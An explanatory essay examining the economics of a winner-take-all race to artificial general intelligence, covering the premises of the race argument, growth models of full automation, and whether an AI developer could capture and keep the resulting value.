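# Winner-take-all races to artificial general intelligence: the size of the prize, who could keep it, and what racing does to safety

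## The argument and the economic terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task a human worker can. A winner-take-all race to AGI is a competition in which the developer that builds it first collects all or nearly all of the reward, while the others recover little of what they spent. Some economists and AI developers think the rivalry between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is such a race or soon will be. They worry mostly about safety, because a developer that stands to lose everything by coming second has a reason to skip precautions. It may still have that reason even when the resulting accident would ruin careful developers as well as careless ones.

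Definitions of AGI differ in how much human work it must be able to do. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour, meaning that a firm can swap one for the other at a fixed rate, however much of either it already uses. OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar, defining AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". AGI that met only this lower bar could leave some tasks to people, and even a small remainder could hold back a good deal of growth.

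### The five premises

The case for expecting such a race, and for fearing it, comes down to five claims.

1. AGI could replace human labour across the economy, with returns that are very large or have no upper limit.
2. Its developer could keep much of that value.
3. Whoever arrived first would stay ahead.
4. A prize of this kind makes rivals spend heavily and hurry.
5. Hurrying takes resources away from safety, even when a disaster would hit everyone.

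If all five held, the developers would be in a race that each of them might prefer to call off. A company that slowed down alone would lose the prize to a rival and still face the danger, because the rival's system could fail too. Appeals to one company's conscience would therefore achieve little. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, states the argument in about its strictest form. Tan assumes that AGI does all human cognitive work at zero marginal cost (one more hour of machine work costs nothing), that the developer who comes second gets approximately nothing, and that a failure ruins both. From these assumptions, Tan derives a range of conditions in which rational rivals deploy their systems even though they expect to lose on average by doing so.

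Few people hold all five claims in that form, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. On the replacement of labour, economists usually model technology as making human work more productive, as Sytsma acknowledges, and perfect substitution is a limiting case. If people are still needed for some tasks, the prize may be limited. That would make the race smaller but wouldn't end it, since firms have long raced for patents worth far less than a whole economy.

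Or suppose the returns are enormous, but four companies sell systems that customers can hardly tell apart. Competition would then push the price of machine work down towards its cost, and the gains would go to AGI's users rather than its makers. A lead can also be worth a fortune for two years and then nothing once rivals have copied it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites research on other industries in which latecomers often did better than pioneers, and acknowledges that a weak first-mover advantage would give companies less reason to race to the bottom on safety.

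The two claims about behaviour can also fail. A big prize does not always make competitors hurry. Tan describes earlier work by the economist Helen Weeds in which two firms compete for a winner-take-all patent, and both hold back when the technology is uncertain enough. Tan thinks AGI is different, because waiting gives no protection against a disaster that the other side causes. This argument depends heavily on the disaster harming both sides and on the runner-up getting almost nothing.

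Some safety measures help sell a product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to regulate advanced AI, observes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should increase safety spending for many types of accident. For example, a company whose chatbot leaks customers' data quickly loses sales. The study argues that AI companies nonetheless neglect research on rare catastrophes, where customer complaints would come too late. This claim is narrower than premise 5 and easier to defend.

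Premises 1 to 3 can cause a race even if they are false, as long as developers believe them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this point about the heads of AI companies, whom it regards as basically rational people convinced that winning the race means deciding humanity's fate. A developer who expects a permanent lead will invest accordingly, even if the real lead would last only eighteen months. Evidence that leads fade therefore weakens the case for racing, but it slows developers only if they believe it.

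### The economic terms

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, offer the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as candidates. Ordinary kitchens would not have washing machines or refrigerators, for example, without electric motors to turn the drum and the compressor. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also require that the technology keep improving and that its progress make research in the industries that use it more productive. Wide use of AGI would make the total returns large, which supports premise 1. But much of the gain would arise inside other people's businesses, where the inventor would find it harder to collect, and this counts against premise 2.

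The labour share of income is the part of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay. If a bakery adds $100,000 of value to its flour in a month and pays its staff $53,000, its labour share is 53 percent. The rest goes to the owners of assets such as ovens, buildings and patents. Fortune (2026) reported a US labour share of 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since records began in 1947. It has since fallen to 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The International Labour Organization estimates the world share at 52.3 percent, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*.

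These percentages give a first idea of the size of the prize. If machines did the work that people do now at no cost, and the economy produced no more than before, the saving would be a little over half of all income. That sum is large but finite, and any larger return has to come from producing more.

In economics, rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. The only petrol station on a long desert road can charge well over its costs, and the excess is rent. Competition from a second station across the road would remove most of that rent. Inventors earn rent from the time they launch a product until good copies arrive. Premise 2 concerns how large the rent from AGI would be, and premise 3 implies that it would last.

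An externality is an effect of someone's decision on people who had no part in it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, explains that problems arise when prices do not fully capture such costs. For example, a man who burns his garden waste saves himself a trip to the tip, but his neighbours have to take in their washing because of the smoke. He may dislike the smoke too, but he considers only how it affects him.

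Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same reasoning to the leading AI companies, or labs. Suppose three labs would each lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, and one of them considers a shortcut that adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The shortcut adds $3 billion to the industry's expected losses, but only $1 billion of that falls on the lab making the decision. If the shortcut is worth $2 billion to that lab, it goes ahead. The $2 billion expected loss to the other two labs is the hazard externality. This figure excludes losses to everyone who does not own an AI lab.

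A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. When the whole audience at a concert stands, each person sees about as well as if everyone were seated, but standing is more tiring. Anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage. Everybody standing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though everyone would be better off if they all sat. The pessimistic view of AI development is that labs are in a similar position, where all of them might prefer a slower pace but none gains by slowing first. Whether this is right depends on the payoffs, which is why so much of the dispute concerns the size and durability of the prize.

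Writers use "winner-take-all" in both a loose and a strict sense, which causes confusion. In *Falling Behind* (2007), his testimony to a committee of the US Congress, the economist Robert Frank uses it loosely, for a market in which small differences in performance bring enormous differences in reward. In his example, the tax program TurboTax may have been only slightly better than its nearest rival, but its developer earned enormously more, and the lower-ranked programs quickly disappeared. Under a similar definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), one company captures a very large share of the market even if consumers only slightly prefer its product. In the strict sense, the runner-up gets nothing, like the losing candidate for mayor, and Tan's model comes close to this.

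In a winner-take-most market, those who don't come first still make a living. The Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, compares two rock bands in a year when U2 earned $69 million and Aerosmith earned $25 million. Gan's model of an AI race is also winner-take-most. In its baseline, half of the labs' stake is a prize that depends on the order of arrival, and surviving labs keep the other half wherever they finish. Gan assumed that fraction and did not measure it. It matters a good deal, because the more a lab keeps without winning, the less it gains by overtaking and the more it has to lose in a catastrophe.

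### Where the idea came from

The economic ideas behind the argument are older than the worry about AI. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), Sherwin Rosen of the University of Chicago asked why top performers earn so much more than those in the next rank, when most of the audience can barely hear the difference. In their 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society*, Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued that technology had spread the reward structure of sport and entertainment to the rest of the economy. Recorded music lets the best musicians reach listeners everywhere at once, and the personal computer let a handful of programmers replace thousands of tax accountants.

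Frank and Cook, in their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society*, also describe how contestants make wasteful investments that cancel out. For example, if every athlete takes steroids, the ranking stays roughly the same and everyone's health is worse. They propose a kind of arms control that binds all competitors, such as a ban on steroids. Proposals for common limits on AI development follow the same logic. Gan's model descends from a separate line of work on patent races, which began around 1980.

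The idea that a winner could keep the prize for ever, which neither literature supposed, entered the AI debate chiefly through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives its definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A project with such an advantage could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination.

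Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the historical cases he examined, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the transition took decades, a six-month lead would make little difference. If it took weeks, the leader would finish before the follower began. Even a project that began its own rapid improvement shortly after the leader could be far less capable at the critical moment, because the improvement accelerates.

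In a dissent to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime at least through a country or coalition. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, so it normally sells or leases what it has. Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would need about a hundredfold jump, so the growth of AI companies has weakened this objection since 2014. His more general point still holds: anyone who expects a decisive lead must explain why AI is unlike other technologies. Grace adds that an AI system could outperform humanity without giving anyone dominance, if many owners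 ran copies of it for their own ends. RAND's newer term, decisive economic advantage, covers leads that become self-reinforcing through economic growth.

Formal models of an AI race appeared in the same years. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated one of the first in 2013. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a model in which the team with the highest score wins and a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero. By 2018 economists had also described the race as a contest in which every team spends resources to compete but only the winner receives the prize.

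### Races between firms and races between states

Arguments about "the AI race" often fail to distinguish companies from countries, although the premises do not hold equally well for both. Gan's contestants are labs that compete for commercial leadership. A lab that loses may lose its market or close. The winner is still subject to a government that can tax it, license it or take it over, so beating rival companies does not guarantee that it keeps its lead. Bostrom expected that major powers would want to monitor or control any project they thought close to an explosive gain in intelligence. Christiano, in the discussion below Grace's summary, thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with seizing theirs.

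No such authority has power over the United States and China. Sytsma models two competing blocs of countries, and Tan supposes that the loser of a race between nations would lose its sovereignty, which is far worse than bankruptcy. States also start out larger than labs. When a reader of Grace's summary suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs, Grace found this plausible for a country that already made up a large fraction of the world, but much harder for any small group inside the project. But states also have more to protect if things go wrong, because a government is responsible for a whole population and a lab mainly for its investors.

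The race between the United States and China affects the race among American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the two countries would make it much harder for them to cooperate on essential safety research. Tan reports that some strategic analyses already treat rigorous safety testing as a delay the United States cannot risk in its competition with China. A government that thinks this way will be slow to restrain its own companies. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord does not address how fast they develop AI, and no Chinese company signed it.

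## Whether the returns from replacing human labour could be unlimited

"Unlimited returns" can mean three things. It can mean a very large but finite sum, such as everything the world pays its workers in a year. It can mean growth that continues forever, so that output eventually passes any given figure but never becomes infinite. Or it can mean output that reaches infinity by a definite date. Economists have models that produce each result. The models differ mainly in whether some work remains that only people can do, and in whether AI also speeds up research.

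The estimate that needs the fewest assumptions is finite. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. If 52.3 percent of that goes to workers, as the International Labour Organization estimates, the annual wage bill is about $63 trillion. An investor who discounts future income at 5 percent a year would pay 20 times that amount, or about $1,260 trillion, for the right to collect it every year for ever. If the income grew by 3 percent a year, the same investor would value it at $3,150 trillion, and as the growth rate approached 5 percent, the value would rise without limit. Endless growth can therefore make the present value of the prize infinite, even though the income in any single year is finite. This calculation somewhat overstates the prize, because interest rates would probably rise in an economy that grew so fast, and investors would then discount future income more heavily.

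### Growth from AI workers alone

Economists often describe an economy with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. One that includes AI workers looks like this:

Y = A K^a (L + hM)^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machinery, L is human labour and M is AI labour. One unit of AI labour does the work of h people. A is technology, meaning anything that lets the same inputs produce more. The plus sign between L and hM makes AI a perfect substitute for people. The exponent a is the weight of capital in production, typically 0.3.

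Without AI, and with a fixed number of workers, doubling the capital multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A bakery that buys a second oven for the same two bakers sells more bread, but far less than twice as much. The next 23 percent increase takes two more ovens, and the increase after that takes four more. An economy that reinvests a constant fraction of its income therefore grows more and more slowly, until all its investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment. After that, only better technology or more workers can make it grow.

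AI labour changes this because its owners can buy more of it. If AI does as much work as people do, doubling both capital and AI labour raises output by 64 percent. Once AI does a hundred times as much work as people, the same doubling raises output by 99 percent, because the fixed human workforce then does only about 1 percent of the work. Twice the output then pays for twice the investment, so growth continues at a steady rate even without new inventions.

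Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how fast such an economy could grow if technology did not improve. They call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate. In their model, an economy that saves a fifth of its income reaches that rate once the computing for one AI worker as productive as the average American costs about $15,000. They thought 2023 hardware could already meet that cost if AI software became as efficient as the human brain and the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second.

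The second condition is doubtful. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000, and people would then have to save their entire income to reach 30 percent growth. But Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. Their cost estimate leaves out robots and the effect on chip prices if everyone ordered AI workers at once.

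When the world's population doubles, output may double without making anyone richer, because the extra goods go to the extra people. AI workers don't eat or rent flats, so their output would have to make existing people many times better off. It may be harder to improve what each person consumes than to produce the same things for more people. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss this problem and partly accept it, but they point out that, if resources allowed, raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would increase output enormously without new technology.

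### When AI also does the research

The results are more dramatic when technology also improves. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date.

A Type I explosion requires only that machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at its usual pace. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of goods a year, and the owners reinvest a quarter of this. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year. Once better technology has raised output to $80 per $100 of machines, the stock grows by 20 percent a year, and each further improvement raises the growth rate again.

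A Type II explosion can follow when machines also do all the research. Aghion and colleagues model this with the equation dA/dt = A^(1+φ), in which the speed of technological progress depends on the current level of technology, A. φ (phi) measures how much each advance helps with the next. Suppose technology starts out improving by 2 percent a year. If φ is zero, it continues to improve at that rate for ever. If φ is positive, the rate rises, and the equation gives infinite technology after 100 years when φ is 0.5 and after 50 years when φ is 1. If φ is negative, the rate falls.

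Aghion and colleagues think φ may well be negative, because much evidence suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. In their comparison, AI might be a better fisherman, but there would be no more fish in the pond. But they add that if ideas have become harder to find because no human can master enough of what is already known, AI may not have the same trouble.

Growth could still explode as discoveries get harder if machines also build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States that implies doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If an economy doubles all its machines and AI workers, output doubles, and the extra research eventually raises it by another 25 percent, to about 2.5 times its original level. Each doubling of inputs therefore more than doubles the income available to buy more of them, so the doublings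 come faster and faster.

This allows for some inputs that cannot be increased. If land and minerals had a weight of a tenth in production, doubling everything else would multiply output by only 1.87, but the research gain would raise that to 2.3, still more than double. By Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, the explosion fails only if the inputs that can grow have a weight of less than about 0.68. They regard this argument as fairly strong evidence, but warn that it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

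Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that the outcome depends on the complexity of human work. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do steadily harder tasks. If there is a hardest human task, machines will eventually be able to do everything, which Korinek and Suh consider possible because the brain's computing power is finite. If there is always a harder task, people will always have work, and wages may rise forever if enough hard tasks remain.

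They simulated full automation within 20 years and within five, and found growth about ten times as fast as when automation continues at its historical pace. They then extended the model. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, eventually stopped growth, while adding automated research could make output accelerate towards infinity. Whether the model leads to stagnation or explosive growth depends on which of these effects is stronger.

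### Endless growth without an explosion

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches an intermediate result, in which growth continues forever without exploding. Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy could leave at its present level without much harm. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

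Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A worker is then worth the computing power he or she saves. If it takes ten units of computing to do a plumber's job, and each unit could earn $6,000 a year elsewhere, the plumber can earn up to $60,000. Above that, a customer would use the machine. Wages stay positive, but they stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

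Restrepo's own figures suggest how far off that is. He puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and cites a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. Even at the low end, 8 billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. Computing power would have to double about 16 times to match them, and labour could then still receive up to half of all income. Once computers had ten times the capacity of all human brains, labour's share could be at most 9 percent.

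Korinek and Suh describe wages as collapsing at full automation, while Restrepo finds that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as they would in an economy without computers. These results are compatible because they compare final wages with different baselines. Korinek and Suh's collapse is a fall from the high wages that people earn while they alone can do the last few essential tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises their scenarios, explains that workers then earn what a machine would earn for the same work, as they also do in Restrepo's model. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than without computers because some of them could always move to a zone without AI and carry on as before. He admits that this fails if people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

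When AI does scientific work too, growth in Restrepo's model rises but settles at a steady rate, so there is no singularity. If computing power grew by 30 percent a year, that alone would make output grow by 30 percent a year. Technological progress would add about 10 percentage points if ideas got harder to find at roughly the rate Erdil and Besiroglu assume. Output would then grow at an extraordinary rate of about 40 percent a year indefinitely.

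Restrepo's model has no explosion because it assumes that computing power grows at a given rate, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. If owners instead spent a fixed share of output on computers at a constant price, faster growth would buy more computers, which would speed up growth further, and output in his model would also become infinite on a definite date. The disagreement therefore depends on whether chip factories and power stations can expand as fast as the economy can pay for them. They could for a while, but not forever. Restrepo cites a finite figure, 10^54 operations a second, as a possible long-run level of computing power. An infinite result shows only that growth would become very fast before something the model leaves out slowed it down.

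### Bottlenecks

All these results require machines to do every task that growth depends on. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that the industries whose productivity grows fastest tend to shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, for example, tractors and fertiliser made food so cheap that rich countries now spend little of their income on growing it. They spend more on services that have hardly become more efficient. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the industries that improve slowly.

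The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, more of one task is useless without more of the others, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. At one or above, an unlimited amount of one task makes total output unlimited. Aghion and colleagues show that with an elasticity of one, output can become infinite even if machines do only half the tasks in production and in research, provided new ideas raise output strongly enough. Charles Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and pointed to a correct one by Philip Trammell, so the result stands.

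When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is between zero and one, every task is a weak link that can hold back total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs and the elasticity is one half, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). Output would only double if the tasks made up half of costs, and would grow tenfold if they made up 90 percent. The general formula for the factor is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), so the gain is very sensitive to the elasticity.

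| What machines do perfectly, by share of costs | Output multiplied by, at elasticity 0.3 | At elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half the economy, 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Nearly everything, 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay goes to cognitive workers, meaning people who could do their job remotely at a computer. These workers therefore earn a third of total income. Replacing them with infinitely productive machines would raise output by less than a fifth, much less than their share of income, at the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

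In the formula, however, the replaced workers do nothing and everyone else stays in the same job. In reality, many of the replaced workers would move to jobs that machines can't do, which Erdil and Besiroglu allow for. If machines do 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost, and all the labour and other inputs from those tasks move to the remaining tenth, output rises 100-fold at an elasticity of one half. A factor of ten comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting output, and another factor of ten from each remaining task having ten times the resources. The real figure would be lower, because a translator would need time to retrain as an electrician, and some workers would never make such a switch.

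A 100-fold gain would still happen only once, so its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. Over ten years it would mean growth of 58 percent a year, and over fifty years just under 10 percent. The 100-fold figure also assumes practically unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

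Erdil and Besiroglu also disagree with Jones and Tonetti about the elasticity. They argue that only a value below about one third would prevent a massive rise in output, and they doubt that it is so low, citing estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is below that threshold. The cited estimates measure substitution between capital and labour as a whole, which is likely to be easier than substitution between tasks because it includes cases where a firm moves a task from a clerk to a computer. So the estimates don't show that Jones and Tonetti are wrong. But even at 0.3, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 27-fold gain from automating 90 percent of tasks, because they assume that people and equipment can move between tasks.

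Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation raises the output of research and research speeds up automation. If machines improve as they have across American private business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless there are some tasks that only people can ever do.

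Even in the slower version, the growth rate approaches 19 percent a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, though it takes centuries to get close. Weak links in these simulations mostly delay fast growth, and they prevent it only if people keep some essential tasks permanently. A delay of decades would matter a great deal to a company that has to repay its investors in ten years.

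The historical evidence behind the simulations is less solid than their precise figures suggest. To estimate the past pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in different years. They call this step "heroic". When they halved the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, the minimum yearly advantage of machines over people in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. They also warn in their draft that the numbers may change.

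AGI would remove the human weak links by definition, so the objection applies most directly to AI that falls a little short of AGI. But some bottlenecks don't involve people. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the efficiency of power plants has improved only modestly and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Economic growth has not accelerated in that time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

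### Checking the work

Checking the machines' work could also be a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI labour becomes cheap, the scarce input is human time for checking it and taking responsibility for the results. The paper compares the cost of having a machine do a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of having a person verify the outcome, which depends on how long mistakes take to appear and how much experienced checkers charge. A programmer sees a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a start-up was a mistake.

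In their model, only AI work that people can check adds to output. The rest uses resources and may do hidden damage. Suppose AI agents do 100 units of work and people can check half of it. If the agents' work grows tenfold but the share people can check falls to 5 percent, the amount of useful work stays at 50 units.

This limit differs from Jones and Tonetti's because Catalini and colleagues use an elasticity of one, at which unlimited verified AI labour would still bring unlimited output. Their model therefore has a ceiling only if the share of AI labour that people can verify falls about as fast as AI labour grows. They expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can check to widen, but they do not measure how fast the share falls. If it levelled off, even at 5 percent, verified work would keep growing in step with AI labour.

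Much also depends on whether machines can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. That is a serious problem when similar systems assess, say, a legal strategy, but less so where a mechanical test settles the question. A program that passes a complete set of tests needs little human attention, and in their model machines can take over such testing. Verification seems more likely to hold back medicine, management and long-term investment than software.

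### Forecasts and the size of the prize

Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely, partly because they are about different kinds of AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1 percent higher by the first estimate and 7 percent by the second. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they concern the gradual spread of AI as it looked in 2024, not machines that could do every job.

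Those who expect AI to replace most labour give much higher figures. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it about as likely as not that widespread automation would happen and cause such growth by 2100. These are guesses based on weighing arguments for and against, and Erdil and Besiroglu advise against confidence in either direction.

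Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists take far more seriously than AI researchers do. Some of the disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It gives 13 percent as Jones's fastest case and argues that automation will come sooner than he expects. If forecasters have generally underestimated the speed of AI progress, this objection has some force, because simulations based on past automation would underestimate it too. But earlier progress in AI brings explosive growth forward only if the last human tasks are also automated quickly. Even if AI could do the work of brilliant software engineers and mathematicians tomorrow, most of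 the economy could still be held back by a shortage of builders, nurses and power lines.

Companies are already estimating the size of the prize, although economists don't agree on it. SpaceX, a rocket company with a large AI business, filed a prospectus in May 2026 before selling shares to the public. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the prospectus put the company's total addressable market at $28.5 trillion. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of this, including $22.7 trillion for AI applications sold to businesses. Rockets and other space services account for $370 billion. The estimates cover the whole world except China and Russia.

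The $22.7 trillion for business applications alone is more than a third of the world's annual wage bill and about 1,200 times SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Lichtenberg notes that such figures are notoriously optimistic. A total addressable market is also the amount that customers could conceivably spend on a kind of product from any seller, not the income of one company. If five AI companies each claim the same $22.7 trillion market, they can take in at most $22.7 trillion from it in total.

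The sum may also shrink as AI takes over the work. Suppose companies pay $10 billion a year for contract review, and AI does the same job for a tenth of the price. If the companies order no more reviews than before, the sellers of AI take in $1 billion and the companies save $9 billion. Sales would return to $10 billion only if companies wanted ten times as many contracts reviewed. Even then, the sellers would have to pay for chips, electricity and staff before they made a profit.

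## How much of the value an AI developer could keep

The price of machine work depends mainly on how much competition there is. Suppose an AI can do a legal job that a client would otherwise pay a lawyer $100 to do, and each job costs the developer $1 in chips and electricity. The AI then creates $99 of value per job, and the price determines how much of it goes to the developer and how much to the client.

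Suppose a lawyer charges $100 for a task that an AI can do at a cost of $1. A developer with the only such AI can charge almost $100, because the client's alternative is the lawyer. If a second company has an equally good AI and both charge $50, either can win all the clients by charging $49, and the other must then charge $48 to win them back. This price war, which economists call Bertrand competition, stops near $1, because below that both companies would lose money. The AI is as useful as before, but the clients keep nearly all of the $99 difference between the lawyer's price and the AI's cost.

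Suppose instead that the rival's AI makes more mistakes, so its work is worth only $80, and that the rival sells this work at cost. A client gains $79 by using it. The developer of the better AI must offer clients at least as good a deal, so it can charge about $21 and keep $20. Its rent depends on how much better its product is than the next best one.

| Sellers | Price per job | Developer keeps | Client keeps |
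|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, no rival | almost $100 | almost $99 | almost nothing |
| Best AI, with a rival whose work is worth $80 | about $21 | about $20 | about $79 |
| Two equal AIs | about $1 | almost nothing | almost $99 |

Historically, customers have received most of the value of new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, the developer in the example would keep about $2 of the $99. But the figure is an average for a whole economy and includes many improvements that anyone could copy, such as a better warehouse layout. The maker of a patented drug can keep much more while the patent lasts. An AI developer's share could be nearer to the average or to the drug maker's share, depending on how hard its system is to copy.

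### The case for concentration

The price war above leaves out the cost of training the AI. Suppose training costs $1 billion and clients want 20 million jobs done before the AI is out of date. If one company does them all, its average cost is $51 a job, $50 for training and $1 for running the system. If two companies each train an AI and split the market, the average cost is $101 a job, which is more than the work is worth.

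Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. Railways are a common example. Competition in such a market tends not to last, because it pushes prices too low to recover the upfront investment. One company eventually gives up, and the survivor can raise its price. A newcomer that foresees another price war stays out.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that AI has features that could concentrate the market in a few companies. Training is expensive, and developers compete for the same computing power, data and skilled researchers. AI also has economies of scope, which means that several products are cheaper to produce together than separately. For example, a company that has trained a model to write contracts can also use it for translation and tax advice.

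Two further dangers are tipping and vertical integration. A market tips when a small lead in customers improves the product, which attracts more customers, until nearly everyone uses the same one. This could happen in AI if conversations with users made the next model better. Vertical integration means that one company owns several stages of production. A company that designs chips, rents out computing and also sells AI could supply itself cheaply and charge its rivals more.

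Yet the market that Korinek and Vipra observed in November 2024 was fiercely competitive. A little over a year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's best model had only a 55 percent chance of beating Google's in a blind comparison. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which is close to the case in the last row of the table.

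A larger market also leaves room for more companies. If clients in the example wanted 200 million jobs done, the average cost per job would be $6 with one developer and $11 with two, and both could make money at a price of $15. Korinek and Vipra point out that the market for AGI would be the entire economy. That would support many developers unless training costs rose about as fast as sales. They are more worried about a single company controlling the market, because it would have unprecedented political and social power as well as profits.

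### The case against a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib's main argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) is that matching the world's best model six months later is cheap, although they accept that building the best model is enormously expensive. Several companies, including Meta and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released models that would have been among the best in the world half a year earlier. Anyone can download many of these for free.

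Goldstein and Salib give two technical reasons why a company could follow close behind the leader for much less money. First, a model's ability rises with the computing power used to train it, but each further step costs several times as much as the last. If successive steps cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, a company content to stay one step behind the leader saves $900 million. Second, training methods improve. If improvements cut the cost of a given result by two thirds a year, a latecomer could match the leader's billion-dollar model a year later for about $330 million. Goldstein and Salib expect both effects to continue indefinitely.

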